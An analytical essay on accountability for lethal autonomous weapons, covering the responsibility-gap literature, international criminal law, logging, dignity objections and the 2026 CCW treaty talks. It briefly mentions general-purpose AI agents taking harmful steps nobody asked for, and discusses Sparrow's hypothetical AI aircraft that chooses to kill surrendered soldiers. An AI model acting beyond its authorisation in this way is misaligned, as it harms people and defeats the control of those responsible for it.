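Omand denies that machines can be moral agents, and in his Engelsberg Ideas essay he holds "the commander who set the weights" accountable for the machines' errors. He considers this one of the strongest arguments for his proposal, because investigators can seldom reconstruct what a soldier was thinking in combat. But a commander who sets weights in advance has not chosen the particular people who die, and philosophers and lawyers have argued for more than twenty years about whether such a commander can fairly be held responsible for their deaths.

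### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave a name to the worry that when a machine makes a harmful decision, no person may be fairly responsible for the harm. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and were free to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual settles who had control. An operator who follows it answers for the result, and the manufacturer answers if the machine does something the manual does not describe.
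3. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Matthias thought people would keep using such machines anyway, and that morality and the law would have to adapt.

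The third step is weaker for weapons than for lifts. An army can and should stop a weapon's software from learning once the weapon has passed its legal review, because further learning would soon make it different from the weapon that was approved. The frozen software may still surprise people in a new setting, but testers can measure how often it goes wrong. Matthias does not think statistics help, since knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run almost perfectly does not rule out a mistake by one of them. But people can be responsible for harm that they could foresee only as a risk. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian is responsible even though he did not know beforehand that he would hit anyone.

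Robert Sparrow, now a philosopher at Monash University, made a related argument about war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argues that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people when nobody is responsible treats them "like vermin". Their families are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has made no mistake about the facts, but may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

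Sparrow argues that neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine can properly be held responsible for a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they cannot predict its choices if it learns from experience. The officer sent it into battle, but her orders do not determine what it does if it really chooses its own targets. Nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer in a way that would make anyone feel sorry for it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to their victims or to the officer who takes the blame. He compares them to child soldiers, who act too independently for an adult to control fully but are too young to answer for what they do.

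Omand agrees with Sparrow that a machine cannot be held responsible, but disagrees about whether its commander can be. To some extent, though, they have different weapons in mind. Sparrow accepted in 2007 that existing weapons were like long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shot takes on the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. He still distinguishes such weapons from fully autonomous ones. In an interview for Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he doubted that the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike was fully autonomous, because people had chosen the gas station as the target and decided to launch. The weapon Omand describes applies weights that a commander gave it and has no purposes of its own, so Sparrow's 2007 argument mostly doesn't apply to it. The argument would apply better if an army put a general-purpose AI agent in charge of a weapon,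 since such agents have sometimes taken harmful steps that nobody asked for.

### Responsibility for sending the weapon

The usual reply to Sparrow is that whoever decided to use the weapon is responsible for what it does. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, support this reply with Sparrow's own comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted and armed children in central Africa, and hardly anyone doubts that he is responsible for the killings they carried out. An adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is negligent in the same way. On this view, a machine's partial independence does not excuse its commander, because she knew about it when she sent the machine out.

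Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, reaches a similar conclusion from military practice. If a US Navy ship collides with another because of negligence while its captain is asleep, the captain loses her command because she is still responsible for the steering she delegated. Filler thinks that any gap in responsibility comes from institutions' choices, and he fears that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash" that makes a killing feel technically authorised instead of their own. He adds a condition that Omand does not mention, which is that commanders must be able to foresee reasonably well what a weapon will do. A simple weapon may therefore be ethically better than a more advanced one that nobody understands.

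The captain's case differs slightly from Omand's because losing a command is not a criminal punishment, and a navy can impose it to keep standards high without proving that the captain did anything wicked. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, go further and propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high standing agrees in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. This comes close to Omand's rule, and it would guarantee a victim's family someone to hold to account. But agreeing to take the blame does not make a person blameworthy.

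Simpson and Müller accept that a smaller gap remains. They compare a weapon to a bridge that collapses after the kind of rain that falls once in 300 years. If the engineers built the bridge to a sensible standard, nobody is to blame for any deaths. Weapons would also need a reliability standard. Governments would be to blame for failing to set one, engineers for failing to meet it, and commanders for using the weapon outside its limits. Suppose the standard allowed one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants, and everyone did their job properly. Nobody would then be to blame for that civilian's death, although those who sent the weapon might still owe compensation.

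Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the problem is that too many people are responsible, not too few, as is usually feared. He starts from a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling if he treated the accident as none of his business. He owes the parents an explanation, even if he can only tell them that he did his best and failed. Kiener extends this duty to everyone who helped to cause a harm that their role obliged them to guard against. For a self-driving car, that could include the engineers, the testers, the regulators and the owner, and the number of people involved does not excuse any of them.

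This seems right about what the survivors are owed, and it meets part of Sparrow's demand, because the family would learn who was involved and what their reasons were. But it does not identify a defendant, and in practice each of twenty people may refer the family to the other nineteen. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, describes responsibility spreading in this way across designers, operators and policymakers, and proposes that armed forces name the people accountable for each role. Omand's commander could be one of them, but the case of a single mistaken strike suggests she should not be the only one.

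### One strike and four kinds of responsibility

Suppose a colonel approves a drone's settings, with a weight of 8 on each expected civilian death and a minimum confidence of 0.9. An engineer has trained the software that recognises rocket launchers. A sergeant launches the drone over a town near the front, and jamming cuts the link. The drone finds a lorry carrying drainpipes, classifies it as a launcher with a confidence of 0.94, and destroys it, killing four builders.

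Moral blame depends on what each person knew and could have done. If the engineer tested the software only in open country and told nobody, the fault is largely his. The colonel bears most of the fault if she did not read his report warning that the software misidentified lorries carrying pipes. Both may be at fault, and so may the officials who bought the drone.

Criminal guilt is much narrower. The International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* (1998) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, but the colonel wanted to destroy launchers. Article 30 normally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowing that it might occur is not enough. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the court confirmed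 this in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, when it declined to extend guilt to people who foresee a harm and accept the risk.

An error rate makes this harder to apply. Suppose the colonel knows that the drone attacks a civilian vehicle in 1 strike out of 100, and she approves 300 strikes. The chance of at least one such attack is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. She can be almost certain that the drones will hit civilians at some point, even though any single strike almost certainly won't. A prosecutor could argue that she knew what would happen in the ordinary course of events. Her lawyer would probably win by answering that she aimed every attack at a launcher, and that the same reasoning would convict most artillery commanders.

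Additional Protocol I is somewhat wider. It covers attacks that people make "wilfully", which the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took to include recklessness. As Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains, the Protocol also requires the attack to cause death or serious injury, while the Rome Statute punishes the launching of the attack itself. This affects supervisors who fail to act, because the law seems to allow guilt by omission only where the crime requires a result. The Asser Institute's *Failures to stop autonomous weapon systems as a war crime* describes a weapon programmed to attack tanks that instead attacks a bus full of civilians. A supervisor who watched this and did not press the stop button might be guilty under the Protocol but not under the Rome Statute. The sergeant in the earlier example had no link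 to the weapon and so could not have stopped it.

A recklessness standard would not completely close the responsibility gap either. Marta Bo, a lawyer at the Asser Institute, found that people working with these systems would often not count even as reckless, according to the institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which someone relying on a machine's judgement may lack.

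Command responsibility resembles Omand's rule in making commanders criminally responsible for what others do, but it may not cover what a machine does. Article 28 of the Rome Statute applies when forces under a commander's effective control commit crimes, the commander knew or should have known about them, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" covers carelessness, which Article 30 does not. But Rethinking SLIC, a project on international criminal law, points out that a robot cannot have a guilty mind, so there may be no crime for the commander to be responsible for. The colonel could be liable for failing to restrain the sergeant if he had launched the drone at people he knew to be builders, but she is probably not liable under Article 28 for failing to restrain the drone.

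A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty, and Article 25 of the Rome Statute provides that individual criminal responsibility does not affect the responsibility of states. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations. Nobody has to prove what a particular officer intended. But liability requires a violation, so a state may owe nothing for an honest mistake made after every feasible check.

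| What happened before the strike | Who is to blame | War crime under the Rome Statute | Responsibility of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tested and checked properly | Probably nobody | No | Probably none, though it may choose to pay |
| The colonel ignored the engineer's report | The colonel | Probably not | Probably yes |
| The colonel read the report and accepted the risk | The colonel, more seriously | Doubtful | Yes |
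| The sergeant knew that only builders were there | The sergeant | Yes, by the sergeant | Yes |

Omand's rule holds the colonel responsible in every row, but she is clearly the right person in only two of them. It is also unclear what he wants to happen to her. If he means she should explain herself and perhaps lose her post, an army could adopt the rule immediately. If he means she should go to prison, Britain would probably need a new offence, such as negligently deploying an autonomous weapon.

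Mistaken attacks by people also tend to end without a trial. After an American gunship fired on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people and prosecuted none, reasoning that a war crime has to be intentional. The United States paid $61.8 million for the passengers of Iran Air 655 without admitting liability. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, has defended autonomous weapons partly by arguing that human mistakes leave the same gaps in accountability. Bo (2025), in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, disputes that such gaps are inevitable, whether people or machines make the mistakes. Heller's comparison weakens the case against autonomous weapons in particular, but it gives little reason to leave the law as it is.

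### What a log would prove

Omand believes that logging the weights would make it possible to trace who was responsible. In the case of the drainpipes, the log might record that the colonel approved a weight of 8, and that the drone estimated a confidence of 0.94 and predicted no civilian deaths because it classified everyone in the lorry as a soldier. The civilian penalty in its formula would then have been 8 × 0 = 0, so even a weight of 800 would have led to the same attack.

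A record of the weights therefore reveals very little about a mistaken identification. Investigators could use the log to confirm that the colonel's moral settings were cautious and that the drone followed them, which would help the colonel, but they could not learn from it why the trained network mistook drainpipes for rockets. Matthias noted in 2004 that people can find out what a network has learned only by testing it. Investigators would have to show the software hundreds of pictures of lorries, with and without pipes, until they found the pattern. They would need the exact version of the software and the images the drone recorded, so an army should keep both as well as the weights.

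A log is much better evidence about people. It could disprove the colonel's claim that she had chosen a stricter setting, or show that the sergeant drew the search area around an occupied street. If it showed that the weight on civilian deaths was zero, a court would learn something about the colonel's intentions that it could not reliably learn from soldiers' memories. Filler agrees with Omand that a machine's records can be fuller than an account of a human decision made under stress. But he distinguishes traceability, a technical record of how the system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for the consequences. He treats the record as evidence for holding the commander to account, though somebody still has to read it and be willing to use it.

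In a 2021 article in *Philosophy & Technology*, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps, and a log would help with some more than others. It would help most with public accountability, because officials could no longer say that they did not know what happened. It might help the people involved explain themselves to the victims. It would do less about culpability, because even a perfect record of an honest mistake would not make anyone culpable for it. The fourth gap concerns whether people feel responsible beforehand and therefore take care. An officer who knows her name will be in the log may check the engineer's report, or she may treat a correctly completed log as proof that she has done enough.

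If the drone destroyed its log when it hit the lorry, the loss would help the accused in a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A force that wanted to avoid trials would therefore have little reason to fit a recorder that survives the explosion. Airliners carry crash-proof recorders, but these would be expensive on a drone that costs a few hundred dollars. As a cheaper remedy, if a force uses a weapon that destroys its own records and civilians die, the state could have to pay compensation unless it can show that it took proper care. This rule would be unfair in criminal law, but it seems reasonable for compensation from a government that chose the weapon.

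The log is also produced by software and can be wrong. In Britain, courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters of theft and false accounting based on records from Horizon, a faulty Post Office computer system. Under English law, courts presumed that the computer was working properly, and the Post Office controlled the information that could have shown otherwise. An army investigating its own drone would also control the evidence, so outside experts would need access to the software as well as the log.

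### If the machine never made a mistake

Some critics would object even to a machine that made no errors and kept perfect records. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that a person should deliberate before anyone is killed, and that it might be inherently wrong to leave this to a machine. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012 that people have a duty not to delegate the authority to kill to machines. Both thought that a killing is arbitrary unless someone who can understand its importance has considered whether it is justified. A machine can calculate that a soldier is a lawful target, but it doesn't understand what his death means. On this view, letting the machine kill him violates his dignity even if a careful officer would have chosen the same target.

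In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow accepts that the ethical case for autonomous targeting is stronger than many critics allow, at least in some restricted settings. But he thinks respect requires an attacker, even in war, to stand in some relation to the people he attacks and recognise them as human beings. In his view, sending a machine to kill them fails to express that recognition, or even expresses contempt.

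The obvious reply is that other weapons, such as cruise missiles, don't understand death either. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, argue along these lines that the difference between autonomous weapons and those people already accept is illusory. Sparrow could answer that a person chose the missile's target and can understand what she is doing. That answer works for a missile aimed at a particular headquarters, but less well for an artillery barrage against a wood where an enemy company is hiding, since the gunners know nothing about the individual soldiers and cannot tell which will die. A commander who sends drones against the same company has thought about those soldiers as much as the artillery officer has.

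Mines support Omand's side less than they first appear to. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that anti-personnel mines are immoral partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding who dies, and more than 160 states have banned them. He told Jacobin in 2026 that anti-tank mines hardly worried him, even though modern ones can tell an armoured vehicle from a tractor. If a weapon's lack of understanding were the only problem, both kinds of mine would be equally bad. Most people seem to care more about whether the weapon sorts through human beings. A drone that searches a crowded street and decides who is a fighter is less like the artillery barrage than a drone that attacks radars is.

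The other main reply is that the victims might prefer the machine. Simpson and Müller argue that civilians can reasonably accept a weapon that exposes them to less risk than human soldiers would. They compare it to a dam in a valley where floods sometimes kill villagers. The dam might burst, but if fewer villagers would drown than before, they have good reason to want it. Simpson and Müller add that the risk must be as low as technology allows. It would be strange for a villager to insist on soldiers for the sake of her dignity if they gave her a 5 in 1,000 chance of death and machines gave her a 2 in 1,000 chance.

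A defender of dignity can reply that someone who would rather lose her purse than her life has still not consented to the robbery. That is true, but most people would need a strong reason to impose the greater danger on her. A better reply is that the promise of fewer deaths mainly concerns civilians, while the objection about respect is largely about enemy soldiers, whom the law allows an attacker to kill. A more accurate weapon may well kill more of those soldiers. The soldier in the wood would gain from a machine only if it accepted surrenders more reliably than frightened men do, and he would lose the chance that an enemy might decide not to shoot.

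In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground. The court held that the state would have been treating the innocent passengers as mere objects, and that saving a larger number of lives did not justify this. The ruling supports Heyns and Asaro in one respect, because it put dignity above the number of lives saved. But a minister would have given the order and a pilot would have fired, both fully aware of what death means. Treating people as numbers can therefore violate their dignity even when humans make the decision, and Omand's weights are open to that criticism even if a human officer applies them.

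Germany has made the principle part of its weapons policy. According to the Lieber Institute's *Unity in Principle, Variation in Practice*, Germany holds that humans must make the decision over life and death, and that the amount of control needed depends on the weapon and the setting. The UN and the ICRC warned in August 2026 that the world was close to "crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people, as Moffett reports. Neither position depends on how accurate the machines are, so Omand cannot answer either one by promising fewer errors.

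### The Martens clause

The 2014 commission that Omand chaired took this kind of objection seriously and cited the Martens clause. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, drafted the clause for the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, where delegates could not agree on whether civilians who fought an occupying army were lawful combatants. His compromise left the question open but kept these civilians under the protection of the principles of humanity and the public conscience. Article 1 of Additional Protocol I repeats the idea for both civilians and combatants. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology".

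Lawyers disagree about how to interpret the Martens Clause. The narrowest reading is that customary law still applies when a treaty doesn't address an issue. A middle view is that judges should use the principles of humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules. The broadest reading is that violating those principles could be enough to make a weapon unlawful, even if no other rule forbids it. Few states accept the broadest reading, and no international court has banned a weapon on that basis alone.

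The clause adds little to the argument about civilians, because the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover attacks by any weapon. It matters more for the objection about dignity, which those rules do not address, but relying on it would mean establishing what the public conscience requires. In a 2021 Ipsos survey of 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61 per cent of people opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21 per cent supported it. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to use such weapons when this would protect their own troops. If answers depend so much on the question, a poll can hardly settle the law. The survey is still some evidence of unease, which Omand, who calls the prospect shocking, seems to share.

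### Elke Schwarz on the wrong first question

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks much of this debate has the wrong starting point. In her essay of 28 September 2026 for *Ethics & International Affairs*, she notes that scholars have written a great deal about the responsibility gap without closing it. Institutions have meanwhile turned responsibility into design requirements and checklists for engineers, which mostly concern compliance with the law of war. Schwarz considers this work important but too narrow, because a lawful act can still be wrong. She thinks phrases such as "responsible AI" are so vague that they can make responsibility meaningless while appearing to support it.

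Schwarz traces the word "responsibility" to a Latin verb for making a pledge in return. Responsible people answer to someone, and they must see the people their violence affects as human beings, not data points. A colonel could satisfy Omand's rule without doing this, and might never think about the builders until an investigator showed her the file. Schwarz would start by asking whether current practice is leading to a more violent future.

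Schwarz explains part of the worry in her earlier *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, where she writes of a "de-skilled moral agent". Filler similarly warns that officers who follow checklists and prompts could lose the habit of moral judgement. Omand's system would depend heavily on that habit, because somebody has to choose good weights. If machines made most of the decisions for twenty years, the next generation of commanders would set weights for choices they had never had to make themselves.

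Schwarz's question is hard to answer because nobody can say with much confidence whether a given drone will lead to more wars. An officer who has to approve a strike tonight also needs to know whether it is lawful. Schwarz and Dorsey have called for clear, binding rules on autonomous weapons, so Schwarz does not dismiss the law. Asking about compliance first would do little harm if governments then asked about the total amount of violence, but weapons reviews do not require them to.

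Omand does not ask that question either. In the invented comparison of human crews with a drone fleet, the drones made fewer wrongful attacks per 1,000 strikes, 29 against about 50. If the same force carried out 2,000 strikes because drones were cheap and risked no pilots, the average number of wrongful attacks would rise to 58. Keeping a complete log and naming a commander for every strike would not reduce that number.

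## Rival weapons, and the prospects of a treaty

In his Engelsberg Ideas essay, Omand argues that Russia and China have already fielded weapons that kill without human approval, and that a treaty banning them is unrealistic. He asks whether European countries can then "in all conscience" deny such weapons to their own forces, and concludes that these countries should have the weapons and make them ethical. This argument would apply even if machines made slightly worse decisions than people, as long as going without the weapons was worse still.

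### What Russia, China and Ukraine have used

Omand writes that Russia and China are both investing in swarms whose drones share information and decide among themselves which should attack which part of a warship, an airfield or a city centre, but he does not name any specific weapon. The drones he describes divide up a target that a person may still have chosen.

Omand's claim about China has been true for decades if it covers any weapon that selects and attacks its own targets. In the 1990s China bought the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. But on this broad reading European forces have such weapons too. British warships, for example, carry Phalanx, a gun that can detect incoming missiles and fire at them automatically. Omand's claim is alarming only if it concerns newer weapons that pick out vehicles, buildings or people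 on land.

There is fairly good evidence that Russia is trying to build weapons that choose their own targets. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could find and choose targets by itself. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026) quotes Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, who called the Nvidia chip from the Zaporizhzhia strike "the best proof" that Russia is actively testing autonomous targeting. Testing does not mean that Russia has fielded such weapons.

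The public evidence about China's newer drones is thinner. In 2019 the American defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese companies were selling drones advertised as fully autonomous, including for lethal strikes. Advertisements are weak evidence of what a weapon can do, and weaker evidence of how an army uses it. Omand, a former head of GCHQ, may well have heard more than he can publish, but he gives no evidence that readers can check.

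The most detailed claim that a swarm has killed soldiers on its own is about the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, in which ten drones reportedly killed at least two Russians. The claim became public on 10 June 2026, a week after Omand spoke. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), by the Cambridge researcher Gerald Mako, dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. The drones reportedly entered a "Terminator mode", cut their communications link, searched for targets with on-board AI and attacked.

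The claim comes from the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who has a commercial interest in being known for advanced drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Officially, Ukraine has no weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement, and Small Wars Journal reports that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception.

Mako thinks the test, if confirmed, would be the first publicly reported use of such weapons against people. A possible earlier case occurred in Libya in 2020. A UN panel reported the following year that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones, which could attack without a link to an operator, had hunted down retreating soldiers there. The panel did not establish that any of the drones had killed someone while operating autonomously.

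| Weapon | Evidence that it selects its own targets | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-radar drones and ships' defensive guns | Decades of open use by many countries | Very little |
| Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia | Ukrainian experts' examination of the wreckage | What the software had selected before the crash |
| Russian V2U | Ukrainian military intelligence | How often it attacks without an operator |
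| Ukrainian swarm near Bakhmut | One drone maker's account | Whether the test happened as he describes |
| New Chinese drones | Manufacturers' advertising | Whether the Chinese army uses them this way |

The Bakhmut test complicates Omand's argument. If Kokhanovskyy is right, one of the first countries to let a swarm kill people without human control was a democracy that Britain supports. A Russian official could then cite the test as Omand cites Russia, and ask whether he can in good conscience deny the technology to his own troops. Mako warns that states may adapt to such reports before anyone has confirmed them. Careless claims about what weapons rivals have deployed can therefore speed up the arms race.

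### One objection is enough

Omand's second step is his forecast about a treaty. The main talks take place under the CCW, a convention that countries adopted in 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed properly. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes it as a framework with five protocols, each with rules for one kind of weapon. A new treaty on autonomous weapons would be a sixth protocol.

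The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The advantage of this rule is that any protocol that passes has the consent of the countries that own the weapons. The parties banned blinding laser weapons this way in 1995, and the ICRC points out that they did so before the weapons were widely used. But few generals thought they needed those weapons. Autonomous weapons are already "a reality" and spreading fast, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

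Under consensus, a state can also delay talks without opposing their aim. The previous review conference, in 2021, ended without agreement on steps towards new law, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority that included the United States and Russia. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an annual meeting that was held only informally because Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the other states restricted observers.

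The parties agreed in 2023 to have an expert group work out, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair then produced a draft and revised it from session to session, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Stockholm peace institute SIPRI (2025) saw some common ground on policy among states, though they were still debating which weapons to ban and which to restrict.

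The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, after Russia and the United States insisted on changes. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final version leaves out references to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also no longer covers the design and development of weapons.

Omand wants engineers to build ethics into weapons at the design stage and keep logs that make each decision traceable. Cuts backed by two governments, one of them Britain's closest ally, removed much of the language that could have made his proposal an international obligation.

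### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that an expert group negotiate a protocol during 25 days of meetings in 2027. Kommersant's *Reuters* (2026), a Russian summary of a news agency report, says the United States wanted five years of work on a non-binding agreement instead. According to Jurist, a legal news service, Russia raised procedural objections and argued that humanitarian law already governs these weapons.

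Most governments supported a binding treaty or were open to negotiating one, though estimates of their number vary with the question asked. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, cites a campaign count of 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument and about a dozen that oppose it. Halfway through the conference, the same campaign, Stop Killer Robots, published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist explains that the 98 include states that were only open to negotiating one. If all 98 are parties to the CCW, they make up about 77 per cent of its members. That would be enough to win a two-thirds vote, but the CCW's practice is not to hold one.

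Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the drafting through the last night. He plainly favours a treaty, but he gives enough of the successive drafts for readers to judge:

1. Earlier in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law.
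3. Later drafts offered an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two on Saturday morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the words about prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. Elaborating an instrument commits states only to working on a text, without the commitment to bargain over what they will accept that negotiating would bring. The expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will then decide whether the result is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

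The old mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument, and the new one is to write the instrument, which is a small step. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, defended the result as a "significant step forward". Elke Schwarz called it a "damp squib", and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

Removing the word "negotiate" probably mattered less than either side suggested. The majority lost a public commitment and considerable momentum, but even if the word had stayed in, Russia could still have rejected the protocol in 2028, because adopting it would also have required consensus.

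### Britain's position

Britain has called the CCW its preferred forum, but it has not joined the states pressing for a treaty there. In September 2025, 42 states declared the draft ready for negotiation. Moyes (2025) counts France, Germany and 12 other NATO members among them, but not Britain, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Britain's paper for the annual meeting two months later described the talks as "constructive and detailed" (United Kingdom, 2025).

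In October 2026 an Irish-led group of 50 states, again including France and Germany, called for a strict mandate to negotiate. Britain did not back it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Computer Weekly lists Britain with the United States and Israel in the small minority that had opposed binding protocols.

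The draft's wording does not explain this reluctance very well. In March 2026 it proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. That is stronger than the "involvement" in British policy, but it would still have left Britain considerable discretion. A government that considers existing law sufficient might object to any new treaty. It might also want to stay close to the United States.

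Omand's 2014 commission asked the British government to take a leading role in these talks. Twelve years later, he treats their failure as a fact Britain has to accept when choosing its weapons, much like the speed of a missile. Britain could not have overcome a Russian veto by itself. But the chance of a treaty depends partly on what governments like Britain's do, and a government that gives up because it expects failure makes failure more likely.

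### How far the forecast was right

The November conference supports Omand's forecast, at least for the CCW. Russia blocked the word "negotiate" despite a large majority in favour, three years of preparation and a draft that everyone had accepted in September.

Omand concludes more from the forecast than it supports, though, because states might still agree on some rules even if a total ban is unlikely. The seven states proposed that the conference negotiate a protocol, with its prohibitions and restrictions left open, rather than ban all autonomous weapons. Omand treats the proposal for rules as one for a ban, as does the headline above Edwards's article, which refers to a "global ban".

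Omand also blames Russia and China, but the United States did as much as Russia to weaken the September text. American policy can change with an election, so American opposition may be less permanent than Russia's. China's position is harder to classify. In 2018 it said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that a weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could switch it off and it killed indiscriminately. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so the ban would restrict China very little.

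### Rules short of a total ban

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed treaty rules that would ban some autonomous weapons and limit the rest. It wants to ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons designed or used to attack people directly. All others could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where there are no civilians. The rules would also limit how long, over what area and on what scale a weapon may operate, and would require a person to supervise it and be able to switch it off in time.

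The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for very similar bans. According to Edwards, he would also ban weapons that target people "in practice", even if their designers intended them for something else.

| Use | Under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| A warship shoots down a drone swarm over open water | Allowed, with a crew supervising |
| A drone looks for radars in an empty desert for one hour | Allowed if someone can still switch it off |
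| A swarm kills whatever soldiers it finds in a field | Banned |
| A drone looks for fuel tanks at a gas station in a city | Banned |
| A drone looks for tanks in an inhabited town | Banned |

Omand's clearest cases, the warship and Iron Dome, would therefore remain lawful. Much of what armies do against tanks and artillery would also remain lawful, though many of the weapons they use would need a link to a supervisor. Someone could accept everything Omand writes about the Strait of Hormuz and still support the ICRC's treaty.

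Omand and the ICRC disagree about weapons that attack people or operate among civilians, where he thinks an ethical code could help. The ban on unpredictable weapons could also cover the kind he has in mind, because he changed his mind in response to recent trained AI, and the behaviour of large networks is especially hard to predict. The ban's scope depends on what "sufficiently" means, and negotiators would probably spend a long time defining it.

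The proposal has military drawbacks. If a brigade were holding a line against infantry and jamming cut the link to its drones, the ICRC's rules would bar those drones from searching for soldiers on foot, however good their software was. The brigade would need fibre-optic cables, artillery or more people. An exception is easier to justify for an invaded country that is short of soldiers than for a British warship, so Omand's argument would be stronger if he had started from Ukraine's trenches instead of the Strait of Hormuz. The legal objection would still apply, because wounded and surrendering soldiers may be in the same field.

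### The landmine precedent

States that want a treaty can also negotiate one without Russia and the United States. Governments did this with anti-personnel landmines. In 1996 the parties to the CCW tightened its rules on mines but would not agree to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China did not sign it.

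The Ottawa treaty achieved a great deal without them. Its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost stopped. The treaty also had some effect on outsiders. In 2014 the United States announced that it would stop using anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula, although it loosened that policy in 2020 and sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024.

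The treaty's recent history is much more favourable to Omand. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left it in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. These democracies had accepted the humanitarian argument and then decided that it was too dangerous to follow. Their parliaments faced a question close to Omand's question about conscience. Most members have stayed, including Britain, France and Germany, but none of those three borders Russia.

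Autonomous weapons might be harder to stigmatise than mines. Everyone knew what a mine was, and surgeons could show the injuries mines were still causing years after a war ended. A drone that chose its own target leaves much the same wreckage as one that a pilot steered. But a treaty limited to autonomous weapons that attack people would restrict Finland less than the landmine treaty did, because Finland could keep autonomous weapons that attack tanks.

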